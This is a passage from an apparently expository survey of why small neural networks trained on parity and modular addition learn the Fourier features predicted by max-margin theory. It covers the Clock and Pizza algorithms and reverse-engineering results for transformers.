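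For two-input parity, an optimal network therefore contains only the two kinds of neuron above. Each kind must account for half of the sum of cubed sizes, or one pair of inputs would have a smaller margin. The derivation doesn't fix the number of neurons, because we can replace any neuron with several smaller copies whose cubed sizes add up to the original's. Counting the neurons in a trained network therefore can't test the derivation.

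### More than two answers

Modular addition has p possible answers, and which wrong answer scores highest depends on all the neurons together. The average margin therefore no longer splits into separate contributions from each neuron.

Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score in the margin with a weighted average of the wrong scores, and call the result the class-weighted margin. In the earlier example, the correct answer scores 5 and the others score 3, 1 and −2, so the margin is 2 and the class-weighted margin with equal weights is 5 − ⅔, or about 4.33. The class-weighted margin is never smaller than the ordinary margin, because an average of the wrong scores can't exceed the highest one. It is also a sum with one term per neuron, so the single-neuron search works as before.

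The largest average class-weighted margin is an upper bound on the ordinary margin, but the bound may be too generous. The proof therefore needs one more condition on the candidate θ*. On every data point that q* weights, all the wrong answers with positive weight must tie for the highest wrong score. The two kinds of margin then agree for θ*, and the chain of inequalities closes again:

lowest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ* = lowest margin of θ*

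In the game, the opponent now picks a wrong answer as well as a data point. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues weight the wrong answers equally, so the network they certify must give all p − 1 of them the same score. The conclusions hold for every optimal network by the same reasoning as before.

### The general parity theorem and a trained network

For parity over k of n inputs, the neurons raise their weighted sums to the power k, so the network has degree k + 1 and the matching norm is L2,k+1. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 2^(k−1) neurons, the maximum margin is

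γ* = k! · √(2 / (k+1)^(k+1))

In any network that reaches it, each neuron with nonzero weights

- has zero weight on every irrelevant input;
- has input weights of equal magnitude on the k relevant inputs, and this magnitude is also the length of its pair of output weights;
- has opposite output weights for the two answers, with the sign set by the product of the signs of its input weights.

The construction uses one neuron for each pattern of signs, and counts a pattern and its reverse as one, which gives 2^(k−1). Added together with the right output signs, the neurons cancel every term except the product of the relevant inputs. For k = 3 the identity is

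(a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ + (a − b − c)³ = 24abc

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained a network on parity over 4 of 10 inputs. It had 40 neurons, five times as many as the construction needs, and each raised its sum to the fourth power. They trained it for 30,000 steps of gradient descent with a small penalty on the L2,5 norm. The network's normalized margin approached the predicted maximum of about 0.607, and the neurons with the largest weights had the predicted form.

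These two findings are not independent. Every optimal network consists of the predicted neurons, so a network of fixed width whose margin is close enough to the maximum must be close to an optimal one. Only neurons with small weights can still differ from the prediction, because they hardly affect the margin. The experiment therefore tests whether gradient descent on a network of ordinary width finds the global optimum, which no theorem covers. It did here, but the conditions favoured the theory, since both the neurons and the penalty matched those in the proof.

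### What the technique requires

The method requires the output to be a sum of homogeneous neurons, which in practice means one hidden layer without biases. The exponent in the norm must also equal the neurons' degree of homogeneity. With a second hidden layer, each neuron's effect depends on the others, so the average margin no longer splits into one term per neuron. ReLU neurons are homogeneous, but their averages are much harder to calculate than those of power activations, where most terms vanish by symmetry.

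Outside algebra, the hardest requirement to meet is that the distribution q* be guessable. In the theorems of Morwani and colleagues, the dataset contains every possible input, and its symmetries make the uniform distribution a natural guess. A real training set usually leaves some inputs out, which breaks the symmetry, so the certificate no longer strictly applies.

A network trained on only part of the dataset can still learn the predicted neurons. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, used the same kind of certificate for modular addition of k numbers instead of two. They trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47 on half of the 47⁴ possible inputs, and almost every neuron still ended up with a single frequency, as the theory for the full dataset predicts. Their proof needs 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, which for p = 47 is 184 neurons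 for two numbers and 2,944 for four, though they note that fewer might be enough.

Other researchers keep only half of the method and maximize the average margin, without checking that every point is on the margin.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, a 2025 paper, does this for a network that classifies two symbols, each a random list of numbers, as the same or different. It also replaces ReLU with squares and fixes every output weight at +1 or −1. In the solution, neurons that push the output towards "same" apply identical weights to the two symbols, and neurons that push it towards "different" apply opposite weights. This is the parity solution with lists of numbers in place of single signs.

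The shortcut can go wrong. In two-input parity, for example, a single neuron has the best possible average margin but fails on half the inputs. Fixing the output weights in advance, half positive and half negative, rules out that failure by assumption. The paper acknowledges that training is not guaranteed to reach the maximum margin in its setting. In image versions of the task, similar patterns appeared in networks whose hidden weights changed a lot during training, but not in those whose hidden weights barely changed.

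Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, apply the average margin to a one-layer transformer. The symbols form separate chains, and the network must judge whether one symbol leads to another. In the "no" examples, the two symbols come from different chains. For a model that answers directly, the derivation predicts that a neuron favouring "yes" responds with the same sign to every symbol on a chain, positive for half the chains and negative for the rest. A neuron favouring "no" should have the same proportion of positive responses on every chain. The trained weights were consistent with both predictions. But the derivation assumes that attention is uniform, which measurements roughly confirmed, and that all responses have the same magnitude, so its solution is closer to a well-motivated guess than a proven optimum.

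### A different proof for logical formulas

One can also prove results of this kind without a distribution q*. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) studied formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D and E)", which join groups of conditions with "or" and use each variable only once. Some inputs satisfy one group and others satisfy several, so equal weights are not an obvious guess. Their networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed output weights.

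They proved that the best networks are exactly those whose neurons line up with the groups. For example, one neuron might detect "A and B" and another "C and D and E". Morwani and colleagues describe the proof as taking any network without this property and constructing a slightly altered one that has the property and a larger margin. This method handles ReLU neurons directly, but the alteration has to be designed for the task.

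Bronstein and colleagues also proved that networks that memorize the training examples are not KKT points, so gradient flow cannot converge to them even without a penalty. A certificate pair does not guarantee this, because it identifies the maximum-margin networks but does not rule out KKT points with smaller margins.

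## Deriving Fourier features for modular addition

Morwani and colleagues solved the maximum-margin problem for the small network that adds a and b modulo p. Each of its neurons contributes (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c) to the score of answer c. The limit on the weights is an L2,3 norm of 1, which means that the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors add up to 1. The theorem applies to any prime p above 2, with all p² pairs in the dataset and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The largest possible margin is then

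γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

This is about 0.017 for p = 7 and 0.00046 for p = 71. In any network that reaches it,

- each neuron with nonzero weights has a single frequency j, and its lists u, v and w are cosine waves of that frequency with equal heights;
- the phase of each neuron's output wave w is the sum of the phases of its input waves u and v;
- every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

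The optimization produces waves, even though there are none in the problem statement. The proof is short enough to follow in full.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

The certificate method reduces the problem to finding the single neuron of size 1 with the largest average margin over all inputs, where all wrong answers are weighted equally.

The square expands to u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). Only the product 2u(a)v(b) can favour the correct answer. If we hold a fixed and let b run through all the residues, the correct answer a + b also runs through all of them, so u(a)² raises the correct answer no more than a wrong one on average. The same holds for v(b)².

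Now write each list as a sum of waves. Over a full set of inputs, a product of waves averages to zero unless their frequencies match, so the only terms left combine u, v and w at the same frequency:

average margin = 4/((p − 1)p²) · sum over j of |û(j)| · |v̂(j)| · |ŵ(j)| · cos(θu(j) + θv(j) − θw(j))

The sum runs over the (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. Here |û(j)| is the strength of frequency j in the list u, and θu(j) is its phase. The constant part of each list does not appear in the sum, so any weight on it is wasted.

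Shifting a wave doesn't change its size, so the neuron's phases can take any values. The best neuron has θw = θu + θv, the phase rule in the theorem, because this makes every cosine in the formula equal to 1.

The neuron's size limits the strengths, because the sum of their squares is proportional to its squared size. As in the parity example, a product of three numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when the three are equal, so the three strengths at each frequency should be equal. Doubling them multiplies the gain by eight but the squared size by only four, so a frequency with a share s of the neuron's squared size has a gain proportional to s^(3/2). Compared with putting all the squared size into one frequency, an even split over two gives 2 · (½)^(3/2), or 0.707, times the gain, and an even split over n gives 1/√n times the gain. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, and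 all frequencies are equally good. Its average margin is exactly γ*.

The lookup table from the first section incurs this penalty in full, because its weight lists are spread evenly over all the frequencies and the useless constant. With each neuron's three nonzero weights rescaled to equal size, its margin is 46% of the maximum for p = 7 and 17% for p = 71, and the ratio keeps falling roughly as √(2/p) as p grows. So the margin, unlike accuracy, can explain why training produces waves rather than a lookup table.

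### Why the network needs every frequency

A single neuron can't add. Its squared sum is never negative and multiplies a fixed list w, so the same answer gets the highest score whatever the inputs are. If A, B and C stand for the angles of its three waves, then

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

Only the last term contains the sum of the inputs. Multiplying it by cos C gives ½ cos(A + B − C), which peaks at the correct answer, plus an unwanted ½ cos(A + B + C). The other terms are also unwanted, and they must cancel when summed over the neurons.

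Morwani and colleagues do this with pairs of neurons. For a given frequency j, let cos a be short for cos(2πja/p), and likewise for the other terms. One pair computes

(cos a + cos b)² cos c − (cos a − cos b)² cos c = 4 cos a cos b cos c

and four such products make up the wave that the network needs:

cos(a + b − c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c

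That takes eight neurons per frequency. There are (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so the total is 4(p − 1) neurons, or 24 for p = 7 and 448 for p = 113. The theorem's width condition comes from this total.

Eight neurons of one frequency already get every sum right, but some wrong answer always comes close. For p = 7, the scores depend only on how far an answer is from the correct one:

| Frequencies used | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Margin |
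|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.377 |
| Average of all three | 1 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 1.167 |

Each frequency alone has a margin of 1 − cos(2π/7), or 0.377, but the closest wrong answer is a different one each time. Averaging the three makes all the wrong answers tie and raises the margin to 7/6. Two frequencies reach only 0.80. The difference grows quickly with p: for p = 71, frequency 1 alone has a margin of 0.004, against 1.014 for the average of all 35. (The printed proof gives the wrong answers a total score of 0 instead of −½, a slip that does no harm because the argument only needs them to tie.)

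This shows that all the frequencies together are optimal. The certificate also shows that every optimal network must use all of them. In any optimal network, all the wrong answers must have the same score, and the margin must be the same on every input. As a function of c, the scores are therefore constant except for a spike at the correct answer. A spike contains every frequency at equal strength, and a single-frequency neuron can supply only its own, so the network needs neurons of every frequency. The argument also shows that each frequency must account for an equal share of the sum of cubed neuron sizes, which the theorem does not state.

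### How much depends on the norm

The averages in the table are a fair comparison only under the L2,3 norm, which lets a network divide its output among more neurons without increasing its norm. Under the ordinary L2 norm, n equal neurons produce only 1/√n of the output of one neuron with the same total norm. This favours few neurons, and therefore few frequencies, even though the margin alone would favour many frequencies.

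For p = 7, using all three frequencies still gives a larger margin under the ordinary norm than using one. With eight equal neurons per frequency, the margin is 1.167/√24, or 0.238, for all three frequencies and 0.377/√8, or 0.133, for one. For p = 113, using fewer frequencies can give a larger margin. A network that uses only the frequencies 1, 5 and 25 has a margin of 0.277 in the units of the table, compared with 1.009 for all 56. But it needs 24 neurons instead of 448, so under the ordinary norm its margin is 0.057, about 19% larger than the 0.048 for all 56. The balanced construction with all 56 frequencies is therefore not optimal under that norm, though the three-frequency network may not be either.

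Changing the norm breaks only the step that combines the neurons. Both norms measure an individual neuron by its Euclidean length, so a neuron with one frequency has the best average margin under either.

Other researchers have objected to the choice of norm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the L2,3 penalty non-standard, and *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2025) calls it special. Morwani and colleagues use experiments to defend their broader conclusion.

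They trained two networks of 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. They doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradients shrink exponentially. One network had squared neurons and an L2,3 penalty, as in the theorem, and the other had ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty. For each neuron, they measured the share of the power in its input weights (the sum of the squared strengths) that lay in its strongest frequency. This share was almost exactly 1 in the squared network and about 0.9 in the ReLU network. In both, the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

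This is good evidence that waves appear outside the conditions of the proof. It is weaker evidence against the objection, because the experiment changes both the neurons and the norm, and the ordinary L2 norm already matches ReLU neurons. The objection concerns squared neurons with an ordinary L2 penalty, and neither network has that combination.

He and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons covering every frequency in a ReLU network, this time with the AdamW optimizer and p = 23.

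Weights shaped partway between a cosine and a square wave may explain why the ReLU network has only about 90% of its power in the main frequency. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. A perfect square wave has about 81% of its power in its main frequency and a cosine has all of it, so a shape between the two would have about 90%. The match is only suggestive, because Swaroop used AdamW, whereas Morwani and colleagues used gradient descent.

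Swaroop also compared square and cosine input waves in hand-built networks with 128 neurons and cosine output weights. With ReLU neurons, the networks got 79.7% of the sums right using square waves and 74.8% using cosines. With squared neurons, they got 98.6% right using square waves and 99.97% using cosines. So the exact cosine shape seems to be specific to squared neurons, but Swaroop found a single dominant frequency and the phase rule in the trained ReLU networks too.

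The theorem's conditions on width and margin matter too. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with just one ReLU neuron, trained with cross-entropy and no penalty. For any prime p of at least 5, random initial weights have a positive probability of leading to a final state that mixes several frequencies. In some runs the neuron shuts off, and in others it memorizes a single sum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since one neuron can't solve the task and its loss never approaches zero. But it means that a neuron can fail to specialize, so the single-frequency result describes a whole network near its optimum, not the effect of training on each neuron separately.

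### Adding more than two numbers

In the version of the theorem that Li and colleagues proved for sums of k numbers, each neuron has k input lists and raises their sum to the power k, so the matching norm is L2,k+1. The maximum margin becomes

γ* = 2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2))

which reduces to the earlier formula for k = 2. Every neuron in an optimal network again has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and every frequency appears.

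The proof requires a width of 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1), which comes from the same kind of construction as before. The cosine of a sum of k inputs minus c expands into 2^k products of sines and cosines, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons, so a single frequency needs 2^(2k−1). This gives the same eight neurons as earlier for two numbers, 32 for three and 512 for five. In experiments with three and five numbers, as in the earlier one with four, the networks learned nearly pure waves, and their neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

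Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers, to which the theorem does not apply. For sums of four numbers modulo 31, the matrices that set the attention weights were shaped like two-dimensional cosine waves. This pattern resembles the theorem's prediction, but nobody has derived it from a margin.

They also draw a conclusion about grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples that often occurs in these tasks. In their transformers, the delay became less pronounced as k rose from 2 to 5, and they suggest that harder sums force the network to learn useful features sooner. However, they also reduced p from 97 to 5 as k rose, to keep the datasets similar in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of k from that of p. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't fully explain the pattern.

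### Gromov's random phases

Gromov's explicit cosine weights are nearly the same as those in the theorem, although he found them without using a margin. Each neuron's two input phases are random, and its output phase is their sum. With N neurons, the useful cos(a + b − c) terms then all have the same phase, so their sum grows in proportion to N. The unwanted terms have random phases and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √N. The answer is therefore approximate, but it improves with width. The eight-neuron groups of Morwani and colleagues are a special case in which the phases are chosen to make the cancellation exact.

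Swaroop measured how fast the approximation improves with width for p = 97. With squared neurons, Gromov's weights got 62% of the sums right at a width of 32, 96% at 64 and 99.97% at 128. With ReLU neurons, they needed a width of 256 to reach 98%.

Gromov observed, without proof, that the weights also work with ReLU. Swaroop proved that their accuracy becomes perfect as the width goes to infinity, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar result for any choice of nonzero frequencies, even if every neuron uses the same one.

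Gromov trained his squared networks with squared loss and no penalty. The trained neurons' phases approximately obeyed the sum rule, more closely with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the random construction, presumably because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

The construction can easily be adapted to compute a² + b² modulo p by evaluating the input waves at a² and b² instead of a and b. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of many terms and reports similar periodic weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11. For (a + b)², the construction gets only about half the answers right, because a square has two roots and the output weights can represent only one. Gromov found no such construction for the product ab, although networks can learn to compute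 it.

### Tian's exact solutions for squared loss

Tian analysed the squared network under squared loss, where the target score is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, apart from a shared constant. When written in terms of waves, this loss splits into a separate part for each frequency, and each part contains the same triple product of u, v and w as the margin derivation. The loss is zero if this product, summed over neurons, equals 1 at every frequency and the corresponding sums for all the unwanted terms equal zero.

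Finding weights that satisfy all these equations is hard, so Tian builds them from partial solutions. One operation places two groups of neurons side by side, which adds their sums. Another pairs every neuron in one group with every neuron in the other and multiplies their Fourier coefficients. This multiplies the sums, so any sum that is zero for either group is also zero for the product. A group of two neurons that makes some of the unwanted sums zero can therefore be multiplied by a group of three that makes the rest zero, and the resulting six neurons solve the problem for one frequency.

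Six neurons per frequency are also enough for the maximum margin. In three of them, both input waves have the same phase, which is 0 degrees in one neuron, 120 in another and 240 in the third. The other three repeat these phases with the second wave shifted by 180 degrees. If the output phases follow the sum rule and all the neurons have equal size, every unwanted term cancels. The theorem's width of 4(p − 1) is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since 3(p − 1) is also enough.

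Under squared loss, the network can use even fewer neurons. Tian found groups of four neurons that leave a few unwanted terms, which a six-neuron group at one other frequency can offset, so the whole network needs only 2p neurons. A version of the lookup table with p² neurons is also an exact solution.

To see which of these solutions training produces, Tian trained networks of 512 neurons for p = 23, 71 and 127, using Adam and ordinary weight decay. About 95% of the groups that formed at individual frequencies matched one of the four- or six-neuron constructions. The main four-neuron type made up 47% of these matching groups at p = 23 and 83% at p = 127.

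These networks combine squared neurons with an ordinary penalty, a combination missing from the experiments of Morwani and colleagues, and their neurons still specialize in single frequencies. But this doesn't establish whether the ordinary norm would drop some frequencies under cross-entropy, because the target of squared loss is itself a spike, and fitting it exactly requires every frequency whatever the norm.

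Many different networks reach zero loss, so the loss alone can't explain why training produces small groups. Tian's explanation is that when a large solution is the product of a smaller one and an extra factor, a path of zero loss connects the two, so weight decay can shrink the network along it. Tian has not proved that such a path connects the lookup table to the waves. The explanation also doesn't fully account for which wave solutions training finds, because some of the other exact constructions never appeared.

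## What reverse engineering finds in modular addition networks

The best support for the modular addition theorem comes from networks built to resemble the one in its proof. Researchers have also reverse engineered networks that weren't designed to match the theorem, including transformers. Most of these networks have the single-frequency neurons that the theorem predicts, but many use only a few of the frequencies rather than all of them.

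### Five frequencies in a transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, with the AdamW optimizer. An embedding matrix turns each input number into a vector of 128 learned values. Four attention heads mix the vectors for a and b. Then 512 ReLU neurons and an output matrix turn the mixture into 113 scores.

The embedding contains waves of six frequencies, and the later layers make real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these frequencies k, with w = 2πk/113, the network works in three steps:

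1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the neurons multiply these and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by the matching identity.
3. The output matrix turns these into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every answer c and adds up the five frequencies.

The second step is the hard one because it requires multiplication, and a matrix can only add and rescale. Attention can multiply because it takes a weighted average of the vectors for a and b, with weights that depend on a and b. In this network, each head's weight on a is close to ½ plus the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, apply these weights to vectors of the same frequency, so their outputs include products of waves. The other two heads have opposite waves and nearly identical outputs,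 so their waves cancel and they only enlarge the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mostly from the ReLU neurons.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these activations with the fitted expressions, the loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the parts proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because removing the terms the algorithm doesn't use improved the network's performance.

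They got a similar result at the output. The output weights read ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing. Four more runs from other random starting weights led to the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda replicated the findings modulo 113 and described them in terms of group representations, which also apply to tasks other than addition.

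As in the example for p = 7, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 times as much as the correct one, because 14 · 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990 times as much, so adding the two waves separates it from the correct answer. If all five waves had equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be off by 16 and would score 0.52 times as much as the correct one. The margin would be 0.48, compared with 1.009 for all 56 frequencies.

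This doesn't show that training missed the best solution. Under the ordinary L2 norm, which can favour few frequencies, the squared network would have a margin of 0.076 with these five frequencies and 0.048 with all 56. The transformer is a different network, but it is also trained with weight decay rather than the theorem's L2,3 penalty.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the Clock. They trained very similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found another algorithm, the Pizza.

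The Pizza uses the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint depends on a + b, but the factor that scales it depends on a − b and can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices.

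The two algorithms give different scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but the extra factor can still fall to about 0.03. A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

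Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness in a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, accuracy was 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A transformer with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on a − b.

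They also used two measures to sort networks automatically. The first is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two embedded inputs. The Pizza treats the inputs symmetrically, and the uniform-attention network scored 99% on this measure, while the network with ordinary attention scored 33%. The second is how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remains among pairs with the same a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The uniform-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

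Zhong and colleagues blended uniform and learned attention in varying proportions to find out which settings lead to which algorithm. Networks with mostly learned attention tended towards the Clock, and networks with mostly uniform attention towards the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards learned attention. They attribute this to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza with fully learned attention after several tries. Some networks near the boundary may use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

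This sorting covers only a minority of the networks. Of the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer had clearly circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. For the rest, Zhong and colleagues plotted the main directions of the embedding against each other and saw lines or looping curves.

In a network that McCracken and colleagues examined, each looping curve came from plotting a direction that carries one frequency against a direction that carries another. Directions with the same frequency gave circles. This helps explain the unfamiliar shapes, but it doesn't fully explain the low percentages, because Zhong and colleagues scored each direction separately, and a pure wave passes that test whatever it is plotted against. Many of the embeddings must have had directions that mixed frequencies or were not clean waves.

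### How ReLU neurons replace multiplication

The Pizza algorithm does not need attention to multiply, but it must convert the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A ReLU layer can compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a few neurons can approximately double the angle.

The trained networks use many more neurons than this, with phases spread around the circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, interpret such a layer as numerical integration. Let θ be the half-angle w(a + b)/2 and let A be 2cos(w(a − b)/2). A neuron whose input waves both have phase φ then computes ReLU(A cos(θ + φ)). If its output wave has phase 2φ, the total over all possible phases is

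∫ ReLU(A cos(θ + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · |A| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the Pizza's score. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum, just as rectangles approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron corresponding to one rectangle.

The approximation's largest error term falls from about 9% of the signal with eight equally spaced phases to 1.5% with sixteen. In the identity, the integral isolates the doubled angle only if the output phase is twice the input phase. This relation is the theorem's phase rule for a neuron whose two input phases are equal, so the rule also holds for ReLU neurons, even though the proof covers only square activations.

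### All the frequencies or a handful

Transformers learn only three to eight frequencies. McCracken and colleagues saw a similar drop in the number of frequencies in fully connected networks, with 1,024 neurons per layer and moduli n from 59 to 66, once they added a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding. Attention alone therefore can't explain why transformers learn so few.

The number of frequencies then grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained embedded fully connected networks on moduli up to 4,999 and both kinds of transformer on moduli up to 4,013. In all three architectures, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies well.

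They explain why so few are enough by treating the frequencies as a random draw. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight. The correct answer then scores m. A wrong answer is dangerous only if nearly all of the m waves happen to be near a peak there, and each extra frequency makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so m has to grow like the logarithm of n. If we want the correct answer to win by more than δm with probability at least ρ, the condition is

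m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin fraction δ of 0.1, the numerator is 12.67 and the denominator is 2.45, which gives 5.18. Six of the 56 frequencies are therefore enough. For n = 4,013, nine are enough under the same requirements.

The formula is better evidence for logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies than for any particular number. Raising the required margin fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the number from six to sixteen, and the theory doesn't determine which fraction a network should reach. McCracken and colleagues describe the argument as heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola that falls from the peak faster than the cosine does, so it overstates how well the waves separate the answers.

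The frequencies that trained networks learn are also not random. In 100,000 runs modulo 91, a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to have learned 1 or 4 as well. Frequencies related by doubling tend to give high scores to some of the same wrong answers, so a set without such pairs has a better margin than a random set. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network include no such pair, and their margin fraction of 0.48 is far above the 0.1 in the example.

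None of this explains why the number of frequencies drops. A network without an embedding also needs only a handful of frequencies, yet it learns all of them. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Their embedding has room for every frequency, so lack of space can't be the reason. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the 128 dimensions could hold 64 frequencies, and at most 33 exist.

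Weight decay may partly explain why some networks use only a few frequencies. With one-hot inputs, an L2 penalty on the neurons' input weights depends only on the sum of their squares, regardless of how many frequencies they cover. With an embedding, those input weights are the product of two matrices, and the penalty acts on both. For a given product, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. If the sum of squares is fixed and spread evenly over m frequencies, this penalty grows in proportion to √m, so it is 3.3 times as large for 56 frequencies as for five. A second hidden layer also introduces a matrix product. The argument correctly favors fewer frequencies, but it ignores the output weights and doesn't predict how many frequencies remain, so it is only a conjecture.

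### One template for every network

McCracken and colleagues see a single template behind the Clock, the Pizza and the networks with one-hot inputs, and it comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

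A wave can pick out a coset in the same way. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes the same value at every sixth number, so a neuron with that frequency responds to the remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly, but it is high at a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and adding the waves together selects the number where they are all high.

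Researchers tested whether neurons are simple waves by replacing them with fitted ones in networks of one to four layers, over a large grid of learning rates and weight decays with ten random seeds each. In fully connected networks, a sum of one wave in a and one in b worked in every layer, keeping accuracy at 100% for most settings. In transformers, this worked only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

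This is broad support for single-frequency neurons, but the evidence for cosets as such is weaker. Modulo 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common, as expected if the networks were approximating the Chinese remainder theorem. Modulo 91, all frequencies were about equally common, even though some of them also give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their definition of an approximate coset. The template therefore fits the different networks largely because it omits the details that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

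### Votes and false peaks

He et al. studied a case closer to the theorem, a ReLU network for p = 23 that learned every frequency. They trained its 512 neurons on all the pairs, with one-hot inputs. After training, the size of the weights was nearly equal across neurons. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase.

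The phase is doubled because their network adds the two input vectors before applying any weights, so a neuron's lists u and v are identical. The network in the theorem keeps them separate. That looks like a small change, but it alters what the neurons can compute together. For squared neurons with the learned pattern of phases, the total for one frequency is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

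Summed over all the frequencies, the first term gives a spike at the correct answer. The other two terms give spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. For p = 23, in convenient units, the correct answer scores 10.5, the two false spikes score 4.75 and every other answer scores −1. When a = b, the three spikes coincide, and the correct answer's margin over the next-highest score is four times as large.

This network has false peaks, so it isn't the theorem's optimum, in which all the wrong answers tie and every pair has the same margin. More training wouldn't remove the peaks, because the network uses identical input lists for a and b. The wanted and unwanted terms therefore depend on the phases in the same way, and no choice of phases cancels the unwanted terms while keeping the wanted ones. Separate lists would make that possible by letting neurons have different phases for a and b.

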